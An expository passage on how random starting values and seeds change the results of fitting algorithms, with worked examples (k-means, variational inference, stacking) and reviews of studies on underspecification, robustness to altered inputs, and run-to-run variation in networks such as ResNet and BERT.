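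To measure how much the penalty reduces predictive fit, an experimenter would need to compare the model with a copy that had the same additional training on the same questions but without the penalty. Otherwise, gains from the extra training could hide a loss caused by the penalty. The test should also include wordings that weren't used in training, because a model can become stable under a narrow set of alterations and remain sensitive to others, which is why single-step adversarial training failed.

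## How starting values change the result: mathematics and small cases

Whether the starting value affects an approximation algorithm's result depends mainly on the shape of the fitting problem. Some problems have several local optima (solutions that no small change improves), and the starting value determines which one the algorithm finds.

### Convex and non-convex problems

A fitting problem is convex if averaging two candidate solutions never gives an error above the average of their errors. A graph of the error then looks like a single bowl, so a local optimum is always a best solution. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its error is (w − 3)². Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves w a fifth of the way towards 3 at every step. Runs that start at 0 and 10 are still 3.3 apart after 5 steps, but only about 0.0001 apart after 50. If an analyst stops too early, the fitted model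 can therefore depend on the starting value even though the problem has only one solution.

The bottom of the bowl can also be flat. This happens in the earlier example of two thermometers on a metal bar if both readings always equal the temperature to predict in the training data. Any two weights that add up to 1 then fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so their difference stays constant. It reaches (0.5, 0.5) if it starts at (0, 0), and (5, −4) if it starts at (4.5, −4.5). The two resulting models agree when the readings are equal and disagree otherwise. A ridge penalty would give the bowl a single lowest point, so both runs would reach the same weights.

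The error of a neural network is a non-convex function of its weights. Swapping two internal units along with their weights leaves all the network's predictions the same, but averaging the original weights with the swapped ones usually gives a network that fits much worse. The error therefore has many separate low points. Some are the same model with its units in a different order, and others are models that make different predictions. Comparing the final weights of two runs can't distinguish these cases, which is one reason to instead measure churn, the share of predictions that differ between the runs.

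### k-means on four points

K-means is simple enough to work through by hand. It divides data points into k clusters, each with a centre. The goal is to minimise the sum of squared distances between the points and their nearest centres. The algorithm assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Neither step can increase this sum, so the algorithm always stops, but the final sum may not be the lowest possible.

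The points (0,0), (0,1), (4,0) and (4,1) form two close pairs four units apart. If we look for two clusters and start the centres at (0,0.5) and (4,0.5), the centres are already the means of the two pairs, so they stay there. Every point is 0.5 from its centre, so the error is 4 × 0.5² = 1.

If the centres start at (2,0) and (2,1) instead, the points (0,0) and (4,0) are each at squared distance 4 from the first centre and 5 from the second, so both join the first. Their mean is (2,0), so the first centre doesn't move. The two upper points keep the second centre in place in the same way. The algorithm stops at this local optimum with an error of 4 × 2² = 16, having grouped each point with a distant one instead of its neighbour.

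Averaging shows that the problem is non-convex. Swapping the two centres in the best solution leaves the error unchanged, but averaging the original and swapped versions puts both centres at (2,0.5), where the error rises to 17.

A small change in the starting centres can change which of the two outcomes the algorithm reaches. It ends with an error of 16 when it starts from (1.9,0) and (2.1,1). When it starts from (1.8,0) and (2.2,1), it separates the two pairs in the first step and ends with an error of 1.

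The usual remedy is to run the algorithm several times from different starting values and keep the result with the lowest error. If each run begins with its centres on two data points picked at random, a third of the runs pick both from the same pair and end with an error of 16. The chance that all ten of ten runs end there is about 1 in 59,000. Using ten runs therefore improves the fit and makes repeated analyses agree, but it takes ten times the computation.

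K-means++, which Arthur and Vassilvitskii published in 2007, picks better starting centres. The first is a random data point. Each later one is another data point, drawn with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. If the first centre is (0,0), the squared distances of the other points are 1, 16 and 17, so the chance of picking both centres from the same pair falls from 1 in 3 to 1 in 34. Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that the expected error for k clusters is at most 8 × (ln k + 2) times the lowest possible error, or about 21.5 times for two clusters. On these four points, the expected error is 2.9 times the lowest possible before the ordinary k-means steps begin and 1.4 times after them.

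A guarantee about an algorithm's error doesn't ensure that different starting centres lead to the same clusters. If the analyst asks for three clusters, one pair of points has to share a centre and the other has to split. Either choice gives an error of 0.5, so even an algorithm that always found a best solution could split a different pair when its starting centres changed.

Bubeck, Meila and von Luxburg (2009) studied this kind of disagreement in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*. Much of the earlier theory had assumed that k-means finds the best solution, but they analysed the algorithm as people run it, including its local optima. Their detailed proofs mostly concern simple cases, such as data from a few well-separated bell curves. In these cases, if every cluster starts with at least one centre, no centre moves to another cluster, so the result depends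 on how many centres each cluster had at the start. With as many centres as clusters, a seeding method that puts one in each makes nearly all runs agree. With too many centres, the runs disagree about which cluster gets the extra one. Bubeck and colleagues conclude that analysts can reasonably use agreement between runs to choose the number of clusters. An analyst who only wanted stable output might fix the seed, which would hide the disagreement and the evidence that there were too many centres.

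### Variational inference from two starting values

Local optima also occur in Bayesian statistics, where the result of fitting is a probability distribution over a model's parameters. This distribution, called the posterior, gives more probability to parameter values that were plausible beforehand and make the observed data likely. To predict a new observation, an analyst averages the predictions of all parameter values, weighted by the posterior, but for most models nobody can compute this average exactly.

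Variational inference makes the calculation manageable by replacing the posterior p with a simpler distribution q, often a bell curve for each parameter. The computer adjusts the centres and widths of these curves to minimise

KL(q, p) = the average under q of [ log q(θ) − log p(θ) ]

where θ stands for the parameters. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is very large if q covers values that the posterior makes nearly impossible, but it increases much less if q misses values that are likely. When the posterior has two equal hills far apart, a curve that fits one of them perfectly and ignores the other has a divergence of only log 2, or 0.69. A curve wide enough to cover both would also cover the empty valley between them and usually do worse. The fitting problem then has a local optimum at each hill.

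*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two parameters and two observations, (3,2) and (−2,−2). In the model, each coordinate of an observation has a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve that makes extreme values fairly common, and the parameters are the centres of the two curves. Either observation could therefore be an outlier, so the posterior has two peaks of similar height, one near each observation. Yao and colleagues ran variational inference once from (5,5) and once from (−5,−5), and got two distinct approximations. Each understates the uncertainty because it gives almost no weight to the values that are most likely under the other.

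### Weighting runs by held-out prediction

Yao and colleagues combined the two approximations by stacking, which gives each run a weight according to how well the weighted average predicts held-out data. The weights wₖ can't be negative and must add up to 1. Stacking chooses the weights that maximise

Σᵢ log [ Σₖ wₖ × pₖ(yᵢ | the other data) ]

where pₖ is the probability density that run k gives to observation yᵢ when the fit leaves that observation out. The logarithm makes it very costly to give any observation a tiny density. A run that predicts poorly overall can therefore still get a substantial weight if it does well on the observations that the other runs miss.

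Refitting the model without each observation yᵢ in turn would be slow, so Yao and colleagues draw many parameter values from a single fit and reweight them, giving less weight to values that made yᵢ likely. In the example with two starting values, the stacked distribution was closer to the true posterior than the separate runs, but didn't match it. They also found that the held-out scores are poor when there are fewer than about five observations per parameter. Their example has only one, so it illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how accurate the weights usually are.

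Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, apply the same idea to Markov chain Monte Carlo. This algorithm moves at random between parameter values and, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. But a chain that starts on one hill may stay there for the whole run. Analysts often run several chains from different starting values and weight them equally, so the result depends on how many chains happened to start near each hill. With eight chains, the left hill gets 75 percent of the weight if six are on it, but 37.5 percent if three are.

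Stacking largely avoids this dependence, because adding copies of a run doesn't improve the best available average. Two analysts whose chains reach the same hills should get nearly the same predictions, even if the chains split among those hills quite differently. Their predictions can still differ if one analyst's chains miss an important hill. Yao and colleagues therefore recommend scattering the starting values widely and adding runs until the held-out score stops improving.

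Stacking can also discard a bad local optimum. In one test, two thirds of the data came from a bell curve centred at 5 and one third from one centred at −5. The model had the correct shares but had to estimate the centres, so it could swap them. Four of the eight chains got stuck in this wrong solution. Weighting the chains equally would give it half the weight, while stacking came close to the true distribution.

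### Better predictions than exact inference

Yao and colleagues prove that stacking can predict better than the exact posterior if the model is wrong, so it can be useful even when the exact posterior can be computed. Suppose half the observations come from a Cauchy curve centred at 10 and half from one centred at −10, but the analyst fits a single Cauchy curve with an unknown centre. No single centre describes these data. As the data accumulate, the exact posterior still concentrates near 9.8 or −9.8, because a small chance imbalance between the two halves overwhelmingly favours one peak. In a simulation with 100 observations, the right-hand peak had almost 100 percent of the posterior probability, while stacking gave it a weight of 0.52.

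The usual score for such predictions is the average logarithm of the density they give to new observations. For very large samples, the score is about −4.8 for exact inference and −3.1 for stacking, so stacking typically gives a new observation more than five times the density that exact inference does. Stacking scores higher because the runs that got stuck on different hills supply the two curves that the data came from, and stacking mixes them in the right proportions. Here stacking improves the fit as well as making the result less dependent on starting values.

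Stacking has this benefit only when the model is wrong in a way that gives the posterior more than one hill. If the two true centres are less than 4 apart, the posterior has one hill for large samples, and stacking gives the same answer as exact inference. Changing the type of curve can also remove the second hill. When Yao and colleagues fitted a single normal curve to the data centred at 5 and −5, the posterior concentrated near 5/3, where there were almost no observations. Changing the starting values could not help, because every run would end there. If the model is right, exact inference approaches the true parameter values as data accumulate, so stacking can't improve on it in the long run.

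Yao and colleagues also tested stacking on a topic model of *Pride and Prejudice*. The model treats each topic as a list of word probabilities and each of the novel's 2,025 paragraphs as a mixture of topics. They fitted it to 70 percent of the words, running 30 chains from random starting values. The stacked average predicted the remaining words better than the best single chain for every number of topics shown. The average log score rose by about 0.2, or roughly 22 percent more probability per word.

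The stacked predictions also changed little when the chains ran for 4,000 steps instead of 2,000. But 1,000 steps of one chain took up to 12 hours of processor time, so 30 chains of 2,000 steps could take up to 720 hours. Stacking also doesn't produce a single set of topics for the novel, so a reader who wants one interpretation still has to choose among the chains. In the most heavily weighted chain, the leading words of the first paragraph's topic were "mr", "man" and "wickham", and in another they were "elizabeth", "darcy" and "mr".

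### Starting weights and altered inputs

Starting values can also affect how much a trained model responds to altered inputs. The thermometer models with weights (0.5, 0.5) and (5, −4) both have zero error when the two readings are equal, and differ only because they started from different weights. Adding independent random noise with a variance of 0.01 to each reading increases the expected squared error by 0.005 for the first model and 0.41 for the second. An adversary who can shift each reading by up to 0.1 degrees can move the first prediction by up to 0.1 degrees and the second by up to 0.9. The two readings were always equal in the training data, so training did not change the difference between the two weights. A test set with equal readings would not reveal the problem.

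Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, look for a similar effect in networks with one layer of internal units. They assume unlimited data and a target that is a quadratic function of normally distributed inputs. They measure sensitivity as the average squared steepness of the network's output, scaled so that the target function scores 1. They scale test error so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

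For fully trained networks, test error and sensitivity add up to 1, so a network too narrow to represent the whole target might have an error of 0.25 and a sensitivity of 0.75. This network trades fit for stability by ignoring some input changes that should change the answer. The trade-off that matters for an altered photograph of a frog is different, because there the answer should stay the same.

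Dohmatob and Bietti then consider lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the trained network is approximately the starting network plus a learned correction. According to their theorem, the starting network has no effect on average test error but adds its own sensitivity to the trained network. These claims seem incompatible for wide networks. With at least as many internal units as inputs, the theorem gives a test error of zero in the limit. A quadratic function with zero error on normally distributed inputs must equal the target, so its sensitivity must be 1 whatever the starting weights. Unlike the thermometer data, which left one direction unexplored, normally distributed inputs vary in every direction, so any leftover part of the starting network would add to the test error. However, Dohmatob and Bietti report simulations that agree with their theorem, and these are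 hard to reconcile with this argument.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, study deeper networks and measure the average change in the output when random noise moves the input slightly. They derive an upper bound on this change under lazy training. For a network with L layers, m units per layer, d inputs and o outputs, the bound per unit of noise is proportional to

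√(L³m/d) × e^(−m/L³) + √(o/d)

if the starting weights follow He initialisation, a common rule that draws them from a bell curve with a variance of 2/m in the middle layers. LeCun initialisation uses half that variance, which multiplies the bound by (1/√2)^(L−2), or 1/16 for ten layers. Greater depth therefore tends to raise the bound under He initialisation and lower it under LeCun initialisation. Experiments on handwritten digits with 2 to 10 layers showed the same pattern.

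The difference arises because the internal units output zero whenever their input is negative, which removes about half of the signal's energy in each layer. He initialisation doubles the variance of the starting weights to compensate. Without this correction, under LeCun initialisation, both the noise and the image fade as they pass through the layers, and Zhu and colleagues note that deep networks of this kind are hard to train. Some of the apparent stability may also reflect the smaller scale of the output scores, because the margins between them are smaller too.

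Width has a different effect. As the width m increases, the first term of the bound rises until m reaches L³/2, where L is the number of layers, and then falls. The peak is at 32 units for four layers and 500 for ten. In experiments with widths from 16 to 16,384, sensitivity also rose and then fell at every depth. *Robustness in deep learning* attributes this reversal to depth in its conclusion, but its theorem and experiments show it for width.

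Zhu and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer from much smaller starting weights, with a standard deviation of 1/m². The weights then moved far from their starting values, so training was no longer lazy. These networks were much less sensitive to noise than those with He initialisation, and their sensitivity fell steadily with width. All of these results concern random noise, not adversarial attacks.

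### Longer training under attack

Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, test starting weights against an adversary. They mainly study graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. For an ordinary network they prove that an alteration of size ε can change the output by at most

ε × the product over all layers of ( 2ᵗ × ‖W₀‖ + 2ᵗ⁺¹ × ‖W*‖ )

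where t is the number of training epochs (passes through the data), ‖W₀‖ is the size of a layer's starting weights, and ‖W*‖ is the size of the weights that training approaches. The bound grows with the starting weights and with the length of training. But an upper bound can grow while the actual sensitivity stays the same, and this one is extremely loose. After 100 epochs, 2ᵗ is about 10³⁰. Ennadir and colleagues mention a tighter version that grows roughly in proportion to t when the training steps are small.

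They also derive a bound for strongly convex problems, where the loss curves upward in every direction. In this bound, the factor multiplying ‖W₀‖ shrinks with every epoch, as the distance between the two runs did in the example with one weight. Neural networks don't generally satisfy this condition, so only experiments can show whether their starting weights matter after long training.

In the main experiments, networks classified papers in two citation databases, Cora and CiteSeer, while attacks added or deleted links equal to 10 to 40 percent of the total. Ennadir and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times. The attacks succeeded more often when the starting weights were drawn from a wider bell curve. At the 30 and 40 percent attack levels, the choice of width changed the success rate by 5 to 15 percentage points. Larger starting weights drawn from two other distributions also made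 the attacks succeed more often.

Training length mattered too. Clean accuracy rose and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack peaked and then declined. The final epochs therefore added little or no predictive fit and made the networks easier to attack. Stopping at the peak looks like a way to protect the networks while losing only a little clean accuracy. However, Ennadir and colleagues found the peak by attacking the test data after every epoch. A developer would have to find it on validation data, using the kind of attack expected in practice, and the best stopping point might differ for another attack.

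The largest effect occurred in an ordinary network for handwritten digits. Four ways of drawing the starting weights gave similar accuracy on unaltered inputs, but at an attack budget of 0.1, accuracy differed by about 60 percentage points between the best and the worst. The experiment used projected gradient descent as its only attack, so a stronger test such as AutoAttack might narrow the gap.

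These experiments compare rules for drawing the starting weights, such as a wide or a narrow bell curve. A developer can choose the rule, and Ennadir and colleagues found that a good choice improved robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Changing the random seed only produces another draw under the same rule. Averages over ten runs don't measure how much robustness varies between draws, so a developer who trains a single network under the better rule could still get an unusually vulnerable one.

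## Repeated training runs that differ only in chance

To measure how much a network's behaviour depends on chance, researchers train it many times with the same data and code, changing only the random seed, and compare the finished networks. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the data, and it may also affect how the program flips or crops the training images and which parts of the network dropout switches off. Some of these experiments test the finished networks on altered images, because networks that score alike on ordinary images can differ a lot on damaged ones.

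### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline (the whole procedure for fitting and checking a model) underspecified if it can return many distinct models with equally good test performance. The two thermometers whose readings were always equal in training are a small example, because the training data don't determine which pair of weights the analyst gets.

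A model can also fail in use because its training data are misleading, which needs a different remedy. D'Amour and colleagues mention a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs didn't show, so the model with the best predictive fit has to use the ink. Every training run should then have the same defect, and removing it would lower the fit. In an underspecified pipeline, only some of the equally accurate models have the defect, so a developer who can identify them can choose a better model without giving up any predictive fit.

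D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences with stress tests, which use inputs chosen to differ from the training data in ways that matter in use. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, on ImageNet with different seeds. They also took 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another huge image collection, and trained them further on ImageNet. The stress tests used ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage and ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives accuracies in percent and standard deviations in percentage points.

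| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

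For ResNet-50, the standard deviation of accuracy was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on unaltered ones. On the other stress tests, the standard deviation was roughly 2 to 8 times that for unaltered images. ResNet-50 also classifies only about one pixelated image in five correctly, so even a copy that did unusually well would be of little use on such images. The BiT result for altered contrast may matter more in practice. That network is right nearly half the time, so it might be worth using, and copies one standard deviation above and below the mean differ by almost 4 percentage points.

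Accuracy on unaltered images correlated only weakly with accuracy on each kind of damaged image, and every confidence interval included zero. A developer who keeps the copy with the highest accuracy on unaltered images is therefore choosing more or less at random when it comes to accuracy on pixelated ones.

The medical experiments were smaller. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting weights for the last stage of training. The AUC varied more between copies on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Some of this difference is expected because the new camera's set had only 287 photographs, while the standard set had 3,712. If errors on different photographs are independent, the smaller set alone would make the standard deviation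 of the AUC about 3.6 times larger. D'Amour and colleagues report that the standard deviations differed significantly (p = 0.007), but their test doesn't seem to correct for the difference in sample size.

The predicted probabilities are better evidence. Two of the ten copies had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual rates of disease) on each of the four familiar cameras, but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic with the new camera would get different risk estimates depending on which copy it received, and no test on the old cameras would have revealed the difference.

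In a similar experiment with ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions, accuracy varied more between copies for some skin types than it did overall. D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much variation small groups produce by chance. Only one of the four types they tested varied significantly more than that (p = 0.03), which is weak evidence given four comparisons.

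Changing the seed probably reveals only part of the problem. D'Amour (2021) conjectures in *Revisiting Rashomon* that many successful applications have much larger Rashomon sets, because developers also make many other choices that hardly affect the test score.

### A hundred copies of BERT

The best-known earlier experiment used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT comes pre-trained on a large body of text, and developers usually fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further on a particular task. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies began with the same pre-trained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small final layer that outputs the answer.

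The copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on ordinary test sentences. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on sentence pairs that use the same words but don't imply each other. "The doctor visited the lawyer", for example, doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the best copies were only modestly better than chance. The worst labelled every pair as an implication because the words matched.

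*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues that connects this result to local optima. The copies that did relatively well on such pairs and the copies that relied on shared words lay in separate regions of low training error. The ordinary test score could not distinguish the two regions, because both contained models that fitted the ordinary sentences equally well.

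D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the seed used in pre-training matters too. They also pre-trained five copies of a larger BERT and fine-tuned each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings always agreed well with human ratings (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90), but the seeds for both stages affected how much a model relied on gender stereotypes about professions.

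### Starting weights, data order, dropout and arithmetic

Summers and Dinneen gave each source of chance its own seed, because a single seed that controls everything can't show which random choice caused a difference. They varied one source at a time and held the others fixed. For the low-level arithmetic, they switched the variation on or off. They trained 100 ResNet-14 networks on CIFAR-10 for each setting.

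| What varied | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Average disagreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the training images | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random flips and crops | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Low-level arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All four | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One starting weight, by its last binary digit | 0.21 | 10.6% |

Varying all four sources together gave a standard deviation of 0.26 points, hardly more than varying any one of them alone. If the sources contributed separately, the figure would have been about 0.47. Summers and Dinneen attribute this to the instability of training. Any difference between two runs, however small, grows until the networks are about as different as repeated runs ever get, so a second source of chance adds little variation.

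In one pair of runs that began with a one-digit difference, test accuracy differed by 0.18 points after the first pass through the data, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. By the end of training, the gap was 0.12 points.

The result also held outside small photographs. Retrained copies of a small language model predicted different next words in 17.3 percent of cases when the starting weights were redrawn completely, and in 17.7 percent after a one-digit change. ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet classified 20.6 percent of images differently after such a change. Handwritten digits were a partial exception, with 0.30 percent of predictions differing after a one-digit change and 0.56 percent when all sources varied. Jordan later confirmed the main finding on CIFAR-10 but noted that it depends on how long training lasts.

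*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026, submitted for peer review) reports that the spread in accuracy can depend on which source of chance varies. The researchers trained pools of 100 networks, varying the starting weights, the data order or the dropout pattern alone, or all three together. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.3 to 0.5 points whichever source varied. On ISOLET, a table of sound measurements from people saying letters of the alphabet, it was 1.6 to 1.8 points for starting weights and 0.8 to 1.2 points for the other two.

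They then kept the networks in each pool whose accuracy was within a margin of the best, and measured ambiguity as the share of test cases on which at least two of these networks disagreed. On the three data sets of measurements, varying the starting weights generally left fewer networks within the margin but produced more ambiguity than varying the data order or dropout. Adding networks can only increase ambiguity, so the smaller number of networks can't explain the difference. Varying all three sources together gave results close to those for starting weights alone.

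The difference between the two studies may come from the size of the training steps. Apicella and colleagues set the learning rate, which scales each step, to 0.001 for the tables of measurements and 0.1 for images. Jordan cites earlier work in which data order mattered less than starting weights when the learning rate was below its best value. With small steps, a different order may not push the network far enough to reach a different solution. But Apicella and colleagues also used a simpler network for the tables, so their experiment can't separate the effect of step size from the effect of the network.

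Another weakness of the design is that every network in the pools that varied data order or dropout began from the same starting weights, those given by seed 0. Other weights might have led to a different result. On Waveform, a data set of simulated signals, these pools averaged 83.2 to 83.9 percent accuracy, compared with 84.2 or 84.3 percent when everything varied, and the gap may just reflect slightly worse than usual starting weights from seed 0.

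Networks that give the same answer can rely on different inputs. Apicella and colleagues compared which inputs most affected the predictions of networks that agreed on a label. On the tables of measurements, the lists of important inputs overlapped least between networks with different starting weights. Refitting a network may therefore change the explanation for a prediction even if the prediction stays the same.

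### Small changes at different times in training

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when a small change can still lead training to a different solution. They trained a network up to a chosen point, copied it, changed the copy's weights slightly, and finished training both with the same data order and arithmetic. They then compared the two networks by mixing their final weights in different proportions. If some mixture has a much higher training error than either network, a barrier separates the two, and they lie in separate regions of low error.

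Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start of training on CIFAR-10 reliably produced a barrier. The same change produced a much smaller barrier when made after only 0.5 percent of training. Halfway through, only a very large change, about a tenth of the size of the starting weights, produced one. Wider and shallower networks were more stable, as were networks whose step size rose more slowly at the beginning, but combining these architectures with the slower rise did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the very start.

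Two copies of the same model could have a barrier between them just because their internal units are in a different order. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, and the barriers remained. This suggests that the networks compute different functions, although a better matching method might still find an order without a barrier.

Differences in method may explain why these results seem to conflict with an experiment by Summers and Dinneen. They trained networks identically for 50 of 500 passes through the data before introducing random choices, and the final accuracies varied almost as much as when chance was present from the start. Those random choices continued for the remaining 450 passes, whereas Kwok and colleagues made one change and removed all later chance. The studies also used different measures, and Kwok and colleagues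 note that two networks with no barrier between them can still perform differently on individual examples. A developer who removes chance only from the start of training may therefore get networks from the same low region and still see churn.

### The case for test-set noise

Jordan argues that much of the variation in test accuracy between runs does not reflect differences in the quality of the networks. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 for 64 passes through the data. Their average accuracy was 94.42 percent, but some exceeded 95 percent, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 points. For most of the history of CIFAR-10, the two leading methods have been less than a point apart. If changing the seed could really make a network that much better, developers should train many times and keep the best network.

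To test whether the highest-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000. A better network should do well on both. But the quarter of networks that scored highest on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best network on the first half was not above average on the second. Their high scores were therefore luck with those images. By contrast, after only four passes through the data, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

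This happens because a fully trained network's errors on different images are almost independent across runs. The network classified test image 776 correctly in 36.2 percent of runs and test image 796 in 60.7 percent. If the errors were independent, it would classify both correctly in 21.97 percent of runs, and it actually did so in 21.83 percent. The number of images classified correctly therefore varies a little from run to run, even though each image's chance of being classified correctly stays the same.

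This allows an estimate of how much true accuracy varies, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of images from the same source. If n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, then for large n

variance of true accuracy ≈ variance of test accuracy − (1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

The subtracted term is the variance that independent coin tosses would produce. On CIFAR-10, coin tosses would give a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed standard deviation was 0.149. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 0.03 points for real differences in quality. Jordan found a similar value, 0.034 points, for ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

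He also proves that some variation in test accuracy is inevitable if training meets the calibration condition described earlier, under which a label that a given share of runs assign is right for that same share of images. With two classes and little variation in true accuracy, the expected variance of test accuracy is approximately

average error / (2n)

The formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.16 points for 5 percent error and 10,000 test images. Jordan checked it on the 511 two-class tasks made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way, and it predicted the variation almost perfectly.

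The measurements are more convincing than this explanation of them. For more than two classes, Jordan proves only a minimum for the variance, the average error divided by n times the number of classes. On the ordinary ten-class task this gives a standard deviation of 0.075 points, half the observed value, and with ImageNet's thousand classes it is close to zero. The calibration condition, which implies that two runs should disagree as often as one run is wrong, also fails in some of the other experiments. The 50 ResNet-50 networks were wrong on 24.1 percent of ImageNet images but disagreed on only 16.0 percent, and the 100 copies of BERT were wrong on about 16 percent of sentence pairs but disagreed on 6.9 percent. Repeated runs in these experiments made the same mistakes more often than the condition allows. The estimate of true variance doesn't rely on calibration, so these failures don't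 affect it.

### Unfamiliar inputs and single cases

Jordan's conclusion applies to new images from the same source as the training data, and D'Amour and colleagues found the same for such images. They tested whether accuracy varied more between their ResNet-50 networks than it would if errors were distributed among the networks at random. It did on ObjectNet (p = 0.002) but not on unaltered ImageNet images (p = 0.203).

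Noise can explain even less of the variation on the pixelated images. Each kind of damage is applied to the 50,000 images that researchers normally use to test ImageNet networks. Average accuracy on the pixelated images was 19.7 percent, so independent errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points, but the observed value was 2.4. For altered contrast and motion blur, the limit is 0.13 points and the observed values were 0.8 and 0.7, respectively. For altered brightness, the observed value only slightly exceeds the limit. Most of the variation under severe damage must therefore come from differences between the networks that a larger test set would not remove.

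Jordan's own data show this too. He tested 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on several image collections and estimated how much their true accuracy varied. The standard deviation was 0.071 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, a new sample designed to resemble the original ImageNet, and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings. The best and worst of 50 networks should therefore differ by more than a point on drawings, however many drawings the test contains. Jordan does not know why variation appears when the images come from a different source. Underspecification is a natural explanation, since training on photographs does little to constrain how a network classifies drawings.

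The argument about noise also doesn't extend to individual predictions. In Jordan's formula, the noise in the test score comes entirely from images that some runs get right and others get wrong. A standard deviation of 0.145 points over 10,000 images implies that, on average, exactly one of two networks is right on about 4.2 percent of them. Two runs that are equally good overall therefore still differ on at least 420 images, but the score stays nearly constant because the gains and losses almost cancel. The choice of seed hardly matters to someone who cares only about the total number of errors, but it decides whether the prediction is right for a person whose case is among the 420.

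The number of affected cases grows with more runs. McCoy and colleagues found that all 100 copies of BERT were right on 66 percent of the ordinary sentence pairs, all were wrong on 5 percent, and the result depended on the run for 28 percent. Apicella and colleagues found that ambiguity among networks with similar accuracy reached about 50 percent on CIFAR-10 but generally stayed below 20 percent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of simple clothing pictures. A single unusual network among dozens is enough to make a case ambiguous, so these figures overstate how often one refit would change a prediction.

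### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuned copies of a model can also really differ in quality on ordinary test data, which Jordan treats as an exception to his argument. He fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. For the smaller model, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but he estimates that the standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points. Training the larger model several times and keeping the copy with the best validation score should therefore help on new sentences, while doing the same with the smaller model would mostly select copies that scored well by chance.

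More pre-training doesn't always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks generally tolerate much larger changes than networks that start from random weights. In their image experiments, longer pre-training increased this tolerance. But when they fine-tuned versions of BERT saved at three stages of pre-training, the version with the most pre-training had the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. They saw a similar pattern with OLMo, a more recent text-generating model, on mathematics problems. They suggest that a model may fit its pre-training text so closely that it becomes brittle, but they haven't tested this explanation.

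*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks. The variance of accuracy was 12.83 on COPA, which asks for the likely cause or effect of an event, and 12.21 on MultiRC, which asks questions about a paragraph. These correspond to standard deviations of about 3.6 and 3.5 points. Developers usually test on COPA's 100 validation questions, where independent errors alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 5 points. MultiRC's validation set has several thousand answers to judge, so independent errors would produce less than one point. The variation on MultiRC is therefore much more likely to reflect real differences between runs. No seed, including 42, which some developers believe is lucky, was consistently better than the others.

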